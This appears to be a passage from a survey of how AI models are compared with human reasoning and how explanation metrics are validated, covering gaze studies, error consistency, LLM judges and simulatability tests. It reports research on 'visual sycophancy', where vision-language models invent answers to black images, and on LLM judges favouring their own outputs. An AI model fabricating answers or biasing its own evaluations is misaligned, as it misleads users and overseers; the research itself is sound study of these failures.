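A good rank correlation can also hide other differences. CNN-LSTM ranked the patches in a photograph much as people did, but it spread its attention almost evenly over all 196 of them. The students' gaze was as concentrated as if they had looked at only 18 to 26 patches. The model's attention also changed little between the tasks, unlike the students' gaze.

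The results differed again when brain activity was the human reference. When the researchers used the attention maps to predict brain responses in eight other people, the way a model processed the image mattered most, and the way it generated words had no overall effect. The way it generated words had mattered more for matching gaze. A design choice that makes a model more human-like by one reference may therefore do nothing by another.

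Gaze is also an imperfect record of the evidence people use to answer a question. People must look around a photograph to find out what is in it, while these models process all the patches at once. Some of what people look at may contribute nothing to their answer.

### Training a model to look where people look

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, tried to make an image classifier's attention more human. The training used maps of human attention for 10,000 photographs, made from people's mouse activity as a substitute for gaze. Knights adjusted only the attention weights of Google's ViT-B/16, about a third of its parameters. The training rewarded matching the human maps and preserving the final representation used for classification. A control model was trained the same way, but with each photograph paired with a different photograph's map.

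The tuned model's attention matched people's better on every test photograph. Knights also tested for three known human tendencies, which are to look more at living things, to look more at small objects, and to concentrate on few places:

| Measure | People | Original model | Tuned model | Control model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attention to people and animals over other things | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.025 |
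| Extra attention to small objects over large ones | 0.030 | −0.007 | 0.009 | −0.0004 |
| Spread of attention (entropy in bits) | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.38 | 15.41 |

The tuning closed about 14% of the gap with people for living things, 43% for small objects and 10% for the spread of attention. Half of the change for living things also occurred in the control model, which was trained on mismatched maps. This may be because even mismatched maps train a model to focus near the centre.

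Accuracy stayed the same on ordinary, distorted and unusual photographs, which Knights presents as making attention human-like without harming performance. However, the training penalised changes to the representation the model used for classification, so the unchanged accuracy is not surprising. This also leaves open whether the model came to use different evidence or only its attention map changed.

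Knights considers the objection that the model may only have learned to mimic where people look, and replies that the training never directly targeted the three tendencies and that the model went from preferring large objects to preferring small ones. This is not fully convincing, because the human maps contain those tendencies and a model that copied the maps would acquire them. A better test would be to hide small objects and check whether this affects the model's predictions more after tuning than before.

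The method also failed on ResNet-50, a different type of network. Its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and its maps matched people's less well than before.

### Making the same errors

Researchers can avoid maps altogether by checking whether a model and a person get the same cases wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced *error consistency* for this purpose. Two observers agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. Observers with high accuracy will often agree by chance, so the formula corrects for this:

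κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person is right on 80% of images and a model on 90%. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so their expected agreement is 72% + 2% = 74%. If they actually agree on 87 of 100 images, κ = (0.87 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means they are right and wrong on the same images, and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance.

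In the example with four lesions, the dermatologist and the classifier are each right 75% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.625. They agree only on A and D, so the observed agreement is 0.5 and κ = (0.5 − 0.625)/0.375 = −0.33. They have the same accuracy and use the same pixels, but their errors coincide less often than expected by chance.

Error consistency doesn't record which wrong answer an observer gave. If a person calls a truck a bus and a model calls it the sky, the measure counts them as agreeing.

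Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard image classifiers and with CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S did no better, at 0.066, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored 0.080. κ between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S was 0.711, so these two networks shared far more errors with each other than with people.

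The researchers describe consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for two observers to have the same strategy. Consistent errors are not sufficient because different procedures can produce the same answers. Whether they are necessary depends on how much of the error is random. If two people with the same strategy have to guess because an image disappears too quickly, those errors will be unrelated. The human ceiling of 0.331 is useful because people's scores include such random errors too.

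Differences in accuracy also limit κ. Observers with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9 must disagree on at least 10% of images, so κ cannot exceed (0.90 − 0.74)/0.26 = 0.62. If exactly one observer is perfect, κ is always 0. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that people are usually closer in accuracy to one another than to a model. Some of the apparent gap between people and machines is therefore expected even if their strategies are similar.

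Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people classify correctly half the time. Then κ equals the share of a person's right and wrong responses that a model would have to copy if it responded independently on the rest. This makes κ easier to interpret, but a difference in accuracy still limits how high it can go. A model that is right on 90% of such images can agree with the person on at most 60% of them, so κ cannot exceed (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2.

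Small experiments are also unreliable. Even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference between people and machines in an influential benchmark. Klein and colleagues reanalysed earlier results, including those for that benchmark's 52 models. The general difference between people and machines remained, but many differences between models were not statistically significant.

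### Whose reasoning counts

All these comparisons need a human reference, and people often disagree about the right answer as well as the evidence. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared eight image classifiers with several people's labels for each image. For 50.4% of images in a set of animals and vehicles, and 33.5% in a set of facial expressions, people's labels included more than one valid answer but the models predicted only one. The models' uncertainty also poorly predicted which images people disagreed about, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.55.

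Suppose 60 of 100 people label a blurred animal "cat" and 40 label it "dog". One model gives "cat" a probability of 99%, and another gives it 60%. Both models match the majority, but only the second matches the split in people's labels. If the "dog" labels were careless mistakes, the majority label is the better reference. If the image is ambiguous, the first model's 99% leaves out something a user may need to know, for example that an expert should look at the image.

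Averaging maps of evidence has similar benefits and drawbacks. Two students' gaze correlated at only about 0.27, and averaging removes much of the variation unrelated to the photograph. But if half of the annotators judge a facial expression by the eyes and the other half by the mouth, the average map will highlight both. A model that uses both may then match the map better than any annotator does, and score as highly "human-aligned" even though no individual in the study used the evidence that way.

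Giving experts priority seems reasonable when their answers can be checked independently. For example, biopsies can show whether dermatologists diagnose melanoma better than other doctors. There is no such test for whether a face looks sad, and people from different cultures may read the same face differently. Averaging across cultures could hide this disagreement, while using one culture's reading as the reference would mean counting other readings as errors. The gaze results have a similar limitation, because all the participants were undergraduates.

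Researchers can at least measure agreement within and between groups before combining their judgements. If dermatologists agree with one another much more than they agree with general practitioners, pooling their judgements would hide a difference that matters to anyone using the model.

### Copying people or improving on them

Someone building a model to explain human vision has good reason to want it to share human errors and biases, because a model without them would be a poor account of how people see. Fel et al. and Geirhos et al. both have this scientific use in mind, and error consistency suits it well.

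The case for copying people is weaker when the aim is to get the right answer. A perfect melanoma classifier would have a κ of 0 with every dermatologist who ever makes a mistake. Shared errors also reduce the benefit of a second opinion. Suppose a doctor and a model each miss 10 of 100 melanomas. If their errors are independent, about one melanoma will escape both, compared with ten if they miss the same ones. The benefit of independent errors depends on following up every lesion that either flags, which will also produce more false alarms.

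Human-like biases could still be useful because they might make a model easier to understand. Knights argues that people can interpret a model with human-like attention using the same psychological ideas that explain human gaze. A doctor who knows which lesions are difficult for people would then know when to be careful with the model. But this works only if the model also makes human-like errors, which the study did not test.

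Alternatively, the target can be how people should reason. This requires a standard independent of what people actually do, such as biopsy results, the rules of logic or a clinical guideline. People may endorse such a standard without always following it. A dermatologist might look first at the darkest part of a lesion but agree on reflection that the whole border matters. Eye-tracking would record the first look, while an outline drawn afterwards would be closer to the considered view. A model might match only one of these, so a researcher who chooses between them is also choosing whether to compare the model with how people do reason or how they should.

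### Fault or discovery

A model that departs from human reasoning may be using a shortcut, or it may have found something people have missed. The dermatologist in Boggust and colleagues' study thought the skin around a lesion might hold real signs of cancer, but distrusted the model's use of artefacts. An overlap score lowers the model's rating in both cases without distinguishing between them.

Shortcuts such as the surgical ink are a good reason to be suspicious of unfamiliar evidence. But requiring models to use only evidence that doctors already use would prevent them from revealing new signs of disease.

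Fel and colleagues faced the same uncertainty about their main result. The most accurate networks may have differed from people because they had become better at the task. But many ImageNet labels are wrong or doubtful, so the researchers thought it equally likely that the networks had improved at least partly by exploiting shortcuts in the dataset. Some differences from people may be neither faults nor discoveries. For example, a model that processes a whole photograph at once has no need to look around it.

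More data on what people look at cannot settle the question. Researchers would first need to change or hide the skin around the lesion to confirm that it affects the model's answer. They could then test whether that skin still predicts melanoma in images from other clinics and cameras, and examine tissue from outside the visible border. Until such tests support using the surrounding skin as evidence, it seems sensible to treat it as a possible shortcut.

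### What a usable definition must state

A claim that a model is human-aligned is too vague to test unless it states which people the model should resemble, on what task, in which kind of evidence, and for what purpose. Two reasonable claims could differ on all four:

| | Model of human gaze | Second reader for melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Undergraduates | Dermatologists with a good record against biopsy results |
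| Task | Describing a photograph | Deciding whether to remove a lesion |
| Kind of evidence | Where they look | Parts of the image that change their diagnosis when hidden |
| Purpose | Predicting where people will look | Catching melanomas that a doctor would miss |

How to interpret the score depends on the model's purpose. A tendency to look at the centre of the image would make the gaze model more accurate, but it could lead the second reader to miss a lesion near the edge. A high κ between the second reader and the doctor on missed melanomas would mean that they tend to miss the same ones, which would be a reason to choose a different model.

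## Checking the measures against people's ratings

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. The fuzzing score, for which an LLM judge decides whether a feature's description fits the highlighted tokens in a text, shows how hard this can be to establish. Researchers treat a high score as a sign of a good description. For that to be justified:

- people who read the same description and texts should agree with one another about whether it fits;
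- the score should agree with people's judgements;
- the score should not depend on something easier to detect than a good description;
- a higher score should predict an outcome that matters.

One such outcome is whether engineers fix more of a model's errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the gain as the chance of fixing an error with an explanation minus the chance without one. If engineers fix 14 of 20 errors with explanations and 9 of 20 without, the gain is 25 percentage points.

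In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested whether fuzzing scores could be high even when the description is ignored. Chen examined 500 features of GPT-2 Small that have fuzzing scores on Neuronpedia, a public website. Each text on which a feature was active was a 17-token window cut around the strongest activation, so the peak was on the middle token in 91.3% of these texts. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is highlighted had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the LLM judges.

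Neuronpedia had not stored which tokens were highlighted, so Chen had to reconstruct the highlights. When Chen placed the highlights in the inactive texts at random instead, the rule scored 0.880, and its wins over the judges no longer significantly outnumbered its losses. But a rule that only counts highlighted tokens depends less on the reconstruction, and it scored 0.969.

The judges may not have used these shortcuts, since they rarely followed the middle-token rule when it gave the wrong answer, although each judge saw only 16 such items. Still, a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for a description if a rule that ignores the description can score higher. Chen found a similar problem in OpenAI's 2023 data, which list each neuron's most activating texts first. A rule that predicted activity on the first five texts achieved a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations,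 although Chen chose the rule after seeing the data.

Chen recommends reporting a score beside that of the best rule that ignores the description, and repeating the test with shuffled descriptions. On ordinary text cut at random points, one commercial model predicted activations with a correlation of 0.331 from the real descriptions and 0.013 from shuffled ones, so the real descriptions contained useful information. Human judgements are still needed to find out whether people would consider them good.

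### Correlating a score with ratings

The most direct way to check a metric is to have people rate the items it has scored, then correlate their ratings with its scores. *OpenVAM* (Hooshanfar, Kazerouni and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that predicts where people will look in a picture and explains why, for example because a rider's shirt is bright. Its metric, JScore, has GPT-4.1 compare each explanation with a reference text. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the reference texts using maps of where people had looked, and an expert corrected them.

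Fifteen people rated explanations for 100 images. They first looked at each image for five seconds and identified what stood out, so the explanation was less likely to influence what they noticed. They then rated the explanation from 0 to 10 on its coverage of the important regions, its basis in visible evidence, and its reasoning. Agreement between raters on the models' explanations was 0.74 on Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

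The rank correlation between JScore and the average human rating was 0.71 over 200 explanations from two models. It was lower within each model, at 0.68 for OpenVAM and 0.62 for the other. Pooling can raise the correlation if one model's explanations are better overall and the metric detects that difference. The pooled figure may be useful for choosing between models, but the within-model figures are the appropriate ones for choosing between two explanations by the same model.

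JScore was also consistent. Its rankings correlated at 0.93 to 0.95 when GPT-4.1 scored the same explanations again, and at 0.81 to 0.88 when the researchers reworded its instructions. These figures are not evidence that the judge agrees with people, because it could be consistently wrong. A correlation of 0.71 also does not show that people would notice small differences between models, such as the one on one dataset between OpenVAM's largest version (0.730) and the model it was built from (0.734).

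Other metrics have done much worse. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tested seven metrics for counterfactual explanations, such as "the classifier would have called this mushroom edible if it had not smelled fishy". One metric counts how many features change, and another measures how close the changed input is to real examples. The researchers collected ratings of 85 explanations from 167 people, with about 24 ratings per explanation. Correlations between the metrics and the ratings were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining metrics did not reliably help.

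The correlations may be weak partly because of the ratings. Individual raters agreed little with one another, and even their average ratings were only modestly reliable. Random error in the ratings limits how strongly any metric can correlate with them. If half the variation in average ratings is random error, a metric that perfectly captures the other half will correlate with them at only √0.5 ≈ 0.71. The study also had just 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, enough to reliably detect correlations of 0.5 or above but not smaller ones.

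The raters answered separate questions about accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, but a single dimension accounted for 74.1% of the variation in their answers, which suggests that they mostly reported one general impression. A metric that correlated with the plausibility ratings would therefore probably correlate with the satisfaction ratings too, so researchers could not claim that it measured plausibility in particular.

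### Choosing between two matches

Like odd-one-out tests, a forced choice between two options avoids the problem that raters use scales differently. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* used one to test a score for whether a feature in one vision model corresponds to a feature in another. The study used the part of the score that checks whether a probe trained on features from the first model still works on the corresponding features in the second. If it does, the match counts as good.

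Eight volunteers saw the images that most strongly activated a feature in one model. They then chose which of two sets from another model looked more similar. One set came from the matching feature and the other from a random feature. Over 2,063 trials, the results were:

| Features shown | Volunteers chose the match |
|---|---|
| From models with no training to align their features | 51.7% |
| From aligned models, but the probe failed on the second model | 58.6% |
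| From aligned models, and the probe worked on both | 66.5% |

Volunteers who guessed would choose the match 50% of the time. They chose it 66.5% of the time when the probe worked and 58.6% when it failed, which gives odds of 1.99 and 1.42, a ratio of 1.40. Adjusting for differences between volunteers and between features raised the estimated ratio to 1.50, with a 95% interval of 1.24 to 1.81. People could therefore see some of the difference that the score measures.

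People could not see the difference between good and bad matches very clearly, since they preferred a random feature a third of the time even when the match had a good score. The "good" and "bad" matches were also extremes, with probe accuracies on the second model above 0.9 and below 0.2, so the study does not show that smaller differences in the score matter. How often people chose the match also varied much more between features than between good and bad matches.

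Visual similarity may not be the right reference either. If one feature responds to frogs and another to grass, both sets of images could show frogs on grass, and people would reasonably match them. The researchers acknowledge that their study neither proves that every feature has the right meaning nor validates every part of the score.

### Coding behaviour without seeing the score

People may agree more easily about what a model did than about how good an explanation is. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by replacing the image with a black one. They used two main scores:

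- *Latent Anomaly Detection* (LAD) measures how much more probable sentences such as "The image is completely black" become.
- The *Visual Necessity Score* (VNS) measures how much the model's output probabilities change.

Two annotators independently coded 150 cases. They saw the images, the question and the model's answers, but no scores or model names. They recorded whether the answer to the black image acknowledged a problem, whether the final answer had changed or disappeared, and whether the model had answered directly. Agreement was high on all three judgements (Cohen's κ = 0.94, 0.84 and 0.75, respectively).

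On cases where the annotators agreed, LAD distinguished answers that acknowledged a problem from those that did not with an AUC of 0.885, and VNS distinguished changed or missing answers from unchanged ones with an AUC of 0.749. Excluding the disagreements, 4 cases for LAD and 15 for VNS, may have slightly inflated both scores.

This is good evidence that the scores track visible behaviour, but Hong and Quan's main claim goes beyond visible behaviour. They call it "visual sycophancy" when a model registers that the image is black and its output probabilities change, yet it invents an answer. In 20 of 25 such cases, the annotators found a direct answer with no sign that anything was wrong. Hong and Quan conclude that readers cannot tell from the answer that the model registered the black image. For the same reason, the annotators could not confirm that LAD was right about these cases. A probe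 could also distinguish black images from real ones inside every model, but that does not show that the models used the information.

The name "sycophancy" is also broader than what was measured. It normally suggests telling users what they want to hear, and no user pressured these models. Hong and Quan explain that they use the term in a narrower sense, but someone who sees only the headline figure might not know this.

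A third score failed completely. It compared the probability of the model's own answer with that of a fixed refusal, and earlier versions of the paper counted a case as visual sycophancy if the model's answer was more probable. But a model's own answer is almost always more probable than a sentence someone else wrote, even when that answer is a refusal. The model's answer was more probable in 6,827 of the 6,828 cases tested, and the test mislabelled 4,299 refusals as visual sycophancy.

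Correcting the error reduced the share of visual sycophancy from 75.9% to 28.1%. For one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, it fell from 98.9% to 0.9%. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its share of visual sycophancy changed from +0.60 to −0.65, so more accurate models tended to show less visual sycophancy rather than more. The annotators' codes could have revealed the error, because the score averaged 2.20 for direct answers and 1.99 for non-answers. Each score needs its own check, because good results for LAD and VNS were not evidence that the third score was valid.

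Hong and Quan also tested whether the scores predict which answers are correct. Discarding the lowest-scoring half of each model's answers raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on average, whereas discarding a random half lowered it by 0.2 points. Across nine models, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 9.5, and the model that lost accuracy had the most visual sycophancy.

### What raters cannot see

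Annotators can see whether an answer changed, but not why a model gave it. Some studies nevertheless ask people to rate faithfulness. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), participants rated from 1 to 5 whether an explanation accurately reflected the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies, because people who don't know how the model works can judge only whether the explanation seems right.

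Validating a metric against such ratings can therefore favour the wrong explanations. For the melanoma classifier that relied on ink, a metric that scores "irregular border" above "purple ink" would match doctors' judgement but misrepresent how the classifier works. Automating the ratings would not solve this. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) describes PASTA, which uses a model trained on human ratings, including ratings of faithfulness, to predict how people would score explanations. If the raters mistook plausibility for faithfulness, the model would learn the same mistake.

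OpenVAM's explanations describe why people look at parts of an image, so raters could compare them with their own impressions. In a check of 100 images, the objects named in the explanations included the point where people looked most in 54% of images, but the highest point of OpenVAM's own predicted map in only 44%. High ratings from people are therefore not evidence that the text explains the model's prediction.

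Explanations can also affect people's trust in the model. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested four methods for explaining image classifiers, including Grad-CAM. Participants generally believed predictions were correct when they came with explanations. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias and warn that explanations will probably increase trust even when they are wrong. They also note that their tests were far from real uses of these methods.

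Explanations do not always increase trust. In the study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, heatmaps made people more hesitant to recommend a flawed classifier. Still, a rise in trust or satisfaction is poor evidence that an explanation is correct.

Ratings also depend on the rater's expertise. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, experts were the strictest group. They rated the comprehensibility of one system's explanations at 3.75 on average, compared with 4.08 from beginners and 4.19 from people with intermediate knowledge. A metric chosen because it matches beginners' ratings may overestimate how well experts will understand the explanations.

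### Language models as raters

Studies with people are expensive and, as *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) points out, hard to scale, so researchers often use LLM judges instead. An LLM judge may be reliable for one question but not another. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) compared an LLM judge with people on nine measures of explanation quality, using 192 examples with two human ratings each. The rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the average human rating was at least 0.60 on six of the nine measures.

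A correlation can also hide a constant error. A judge that always scores one point higher than people correlates perfectly with them, but it will pass too many explanations if the pass mark is fixed. The study therefore also reported the average difference between the judge's scores and people's.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes comparing the LLM with individual annotators. If three people label the same descriptions, the researcher leaves out each person in turn and checks whether that person or the LLM agrees better with the other two. The LLM passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people.

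*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) used this test on LLM judges of neuron descriptions. Three graduate students labelled 50 items for each of two tasks. On one task, the LLM's average agreement score was 0.89 and the students' was 0.81, and the LLM passed against two of the three students. On the other, the scores were 0.897 and 0.885, and the LLM passed against all three. The test included a margin of 0.15 in the LLM's favour, so an LLM can pass without being as good as a person. Even a clear pass would show only that the LLM can replace another rater from the same group. It would not show that the LLM can judge faithfulness if the group cannot.

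LLM judges can also have biases. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports that a grammar test built from pairs of sentences becomes easier for language models when an LLM replaces the people who check the pairs. The paper also cites earlier findings that LLMs favour their own outputs and cannot replace human annotators for fairness benchmarks. Favouring their own outputs is a concern when the same model writes and judges descriptions, as GPT-4o-mini did in the study of semantic regexes. In that study, the comparison between formats is more reliable than the absolute scores, because the same model wrote all of the descriptions.

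The number of human labels needed to check a judge depends on how precise the estimate of its agreement with people must be. If the correlation between a judge and people is 0.71, the 95% interval is roughly 0.54 to 0.83 with 50 independent items and 0.63 to 0.77 with 200. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many labels. For a judge that gives yes-or-no answers and agrees with people 90% of the time, 50 labels leave an uncertainty of about 8 percentage points either way.

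Checking a judge on rare cases takes more labels. If a model invents answers 5% of the time, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten invented answers, too few to estimate how many the judge misses. It is better to sample separately from the answers the judge accepts and those it rejects.

Hong and Quan's study shows why both samples matter. Their LLM judge decided whether a model had answered a question about a black image or refused. When the judge recorded an answer, the annotators agreed in 91 of 97 cases. But they recorded a direct answer in about two thirds of the roughly 22 cases that the judge classed as "robust refusal". A typical response was that there was no such object and the image was completely black. The judge counted this as a refusal because it mentioned the black image, while the annotators counted it as an answer because it began with "No". More labels would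 not resolve that disagreement unless the researchers first decided what counts as a refusal.

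## Checking whether the measures help people predict the model

Although people cannot reliably rate an explanation's faithfulness, they can use it to predict what the model will do next, and researchers can check the prediction by running the model. A typical test has four steps:

1. Show someone an input and the model's answer.
2. Change the input and ask what the model will answer now.
3. Show them an explanation of the original answer and ask again.
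4. Run the model on the changed input, and compare how often the predictions were right with and without the explanation.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a mole with ink beside it as melanoma. The changed input is the same photograph without the ink, which the classifier labels benign. If 55 of 100 volunteers predict this unaided and 80 do so after reading an explanation that cites the ink, the explanation's score is the gain of 25 percentage points. This score doesn't depend on which explanation people prefer. Volunteers might find an explanation that cited an irregular border more convincing, but those who believed it would wrongly expect the label to stay the same when the ink was removed.

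### Early tests with people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tried to remove several flaws from earlier tests:

- Some explanations give away the answer. LIME's, for example, can include the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore never explained the inputs that participants had to predict.
- Participants who know the right answer can predict an accurate model without understanding it, so the model was wrong on half of the test inputs.
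- A method that is informative about only a few inputs looks good if participants can skip the rest, so they had to make a prediction for every input.
- Accuracy with an explanation means little on its own, so participants first made the same predictions without one.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students gave 2,166 responses about two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Hase and Bansal compared the explanations by model and by type of test.

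Only 2 of the 20 comparisons showed a clear improvement. LIME raised people's accuracy in predicting the income model by 11 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 20. Explanations that pointed to a similar example raised accuracy by 9.5 points on changed inputs, with an interval of about 1 to 18. If no explanation helped, roughly one comparison in 20 would still pass the usual significance test by chance. Practice may also have contributed to the gains, because everyone predicted without explanations first. But the intervals are so wide that some of the other methods may have helped too. Some participants also struggled to remember what they had learned. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) later alternated teaching and testing to reduce this problem.

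An explanation can fail to cover the case people are asked to predict. In one example, the model had classified a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and a method called Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that classification. Participants then had to predict the model's classification of the same review with "bittersweet" replaced by "teary". The explanation applied only to reviews that contained "bittersweet", so it gave them no basis for a prediction.

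Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model gave its answer. These ratings did not predict whether participants would be right. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The study doesn't rule out a modest relationship, but it is a reason not to replace the prediction test with ratings.

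### Heatmaps that show where but not what

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test of heatmaps, with 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some participants saw heatmaps with the first five images, but nobody saw them with the seven test images. Each person took part in only one condition, which avoids the practice problem. One group saw heatmaps computed without the classifier, to check whether any heatmap would help by making people pay more attention.

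The table shows how many predictions were correct in the last session. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Classifier's task | No heatmap | Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

Colin and colleagues measure how accurately people predict the model with and without explanations, then divide the first accuracy by the second. For Grad-CAM on images of huskies and wolves, this gives 84.1/62.9 = 1.34. That classifier relied on the background, such as snow, which is easy to recognise once a heatmap highlights it. Some methods also helped with images of leaves, but none helped significantly with images of foxes.

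Colin and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps failed because they show where the important evidence is but not what it is, the same limitation as with skin lesions. In their data, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike.

Heatmaps that did better on a deletion test of faithfulness were not more useful, and may have been slightly less useful. The comparison covered six methods and three tasks, so it is limited evidence about faithfulness in general. But it fits the explanation above, because a heatmap can highlight exactly the right pixels and still leave out what people need to know.

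### Guessing a model's wider ability

People also make predictions about models without being given any explanation of them. They see a few answers, infer what else the model can do, and use it for those things. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) calls this pattern of inference the *human generalisation function*. The researchers collected such examples and found that people's inferences were predictable, but the inferences matched the models' actual abilities poorly. When mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to give them.

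Suppose a user has 100 questions and, because mistakes would have serious consequences, gives a model only the 20 she is surest it can answer. A small model answers 60 of the 100 correctly, including 19 of those 20. A larger one answers 80 correctly, but many of its mistakes are on questions that look easy, so it gets only 15 of the 20 right. The small model would serve her better, even though the larger one is more capable.

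People may misjudge a language model because they expect it to resemble a person. Someone who can solve a difficult equation can almost always add two numbers, but a model's abilities need not go together in the same way. A profile of the model's abilities on scales of task demands could correct these expectations. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* suggests interfaces that help people see where a model does well. The paper describes people only on average, and their expectations may change as they get used to these systems.

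### Explanations that language models write

Language models can explain their own answers, and a reader may use these explanations to predict other answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls an explanation's usefulness for such predictions *counterfactual simulatability*. After reading an input, an answer and an explanation, a person forms a mental model and uses it to predict the answer to each new input, unless the explanation is uninformative about that input. A good explanation should apply to inputs other than the original (*generality*), and the predictions people make from it should match the language model's behaviour (*precision*).

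That study measured predictions only with explanations, so it could not show how many readers would have been right without them. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added a comparison without explanations. They used yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and seven kinds of changed question. Language models wrote three kinds, and controlled edits produced the other four. For example, "Do all birds fly?" became "Do some birds fly?"

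Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to changed versions of 50 questions. Their accuracy was:

| Changed question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| An assumption reversed | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| A relevant fact added | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| A key term replaced | 0.76 | 0.80 |
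| A quantifier changed | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| All | 0.614 | 0.634 |

The overall gain of 0.02 is about 15 extra correct predictions in 700, which could easily be due to chance. Average confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The explanations therefore raised people's confidence more than their accuracy, although Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model.

Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that participants could apply to the new question. Predictions seem to have been worse when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not covered, or when the explanation contained a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new question. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that the model would judge police officers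 to be in danger, and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

The gains were much larger when LLM judges made the predictions. A weaker judge gained 0.302 on average from step-by-step reasoning and 0.315 from explanations written after the answer, while a stronger judge gained 0.149 and 0.156. With explanations, the judges were less likely to assume that the model would repeat its first answer, especially when that answer was wrong.

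Some of the difference between the judges and the human participants may be due to the scoring. Participants had to guess every time, while the judges first decided whether they could infer an answer. Suppose that without explanations, a judge makes predictions in 60 of 100 cases and gets 45 right. With explanations, it makes predictions in all 100 and gets 75 right. It is right on 75% of its predictions both times, but its overall score rises from 45% to 75% if the study counts a missing prediction as an error. The judges' gains may therefore come partly from making more predictions.

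### Correcting for the room left to improve

A predictor that is already right 90% of the time cannot gain more than 10 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible. Their *normalised simulatability gain* is

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse. The score is unstable when accuracy is already high. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 gives an NSG of 0.50, although it may come from just one more correct prediction in 100.

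Mayne and colleagues gave 18 language models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, short descriptions of patients, employees and other cases. Each model gave a verdict, such as whether the patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five language models then predicted the verdicts on changed inputs, over 7,000 pairs of cases. The changed inputs were mostly other real records that differed from the originals in one or two features.

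Using real records avoids changed inputs that make no sense or that test something other than the explanation. Mayne and colleagues take an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

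Explanations improved prediction accuracy for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 points. NSG ranged from 11% to 37% across models, and from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes across datasets. An NSG of 100% is usually out of reach because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, NSG was 36%, and a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 78%.

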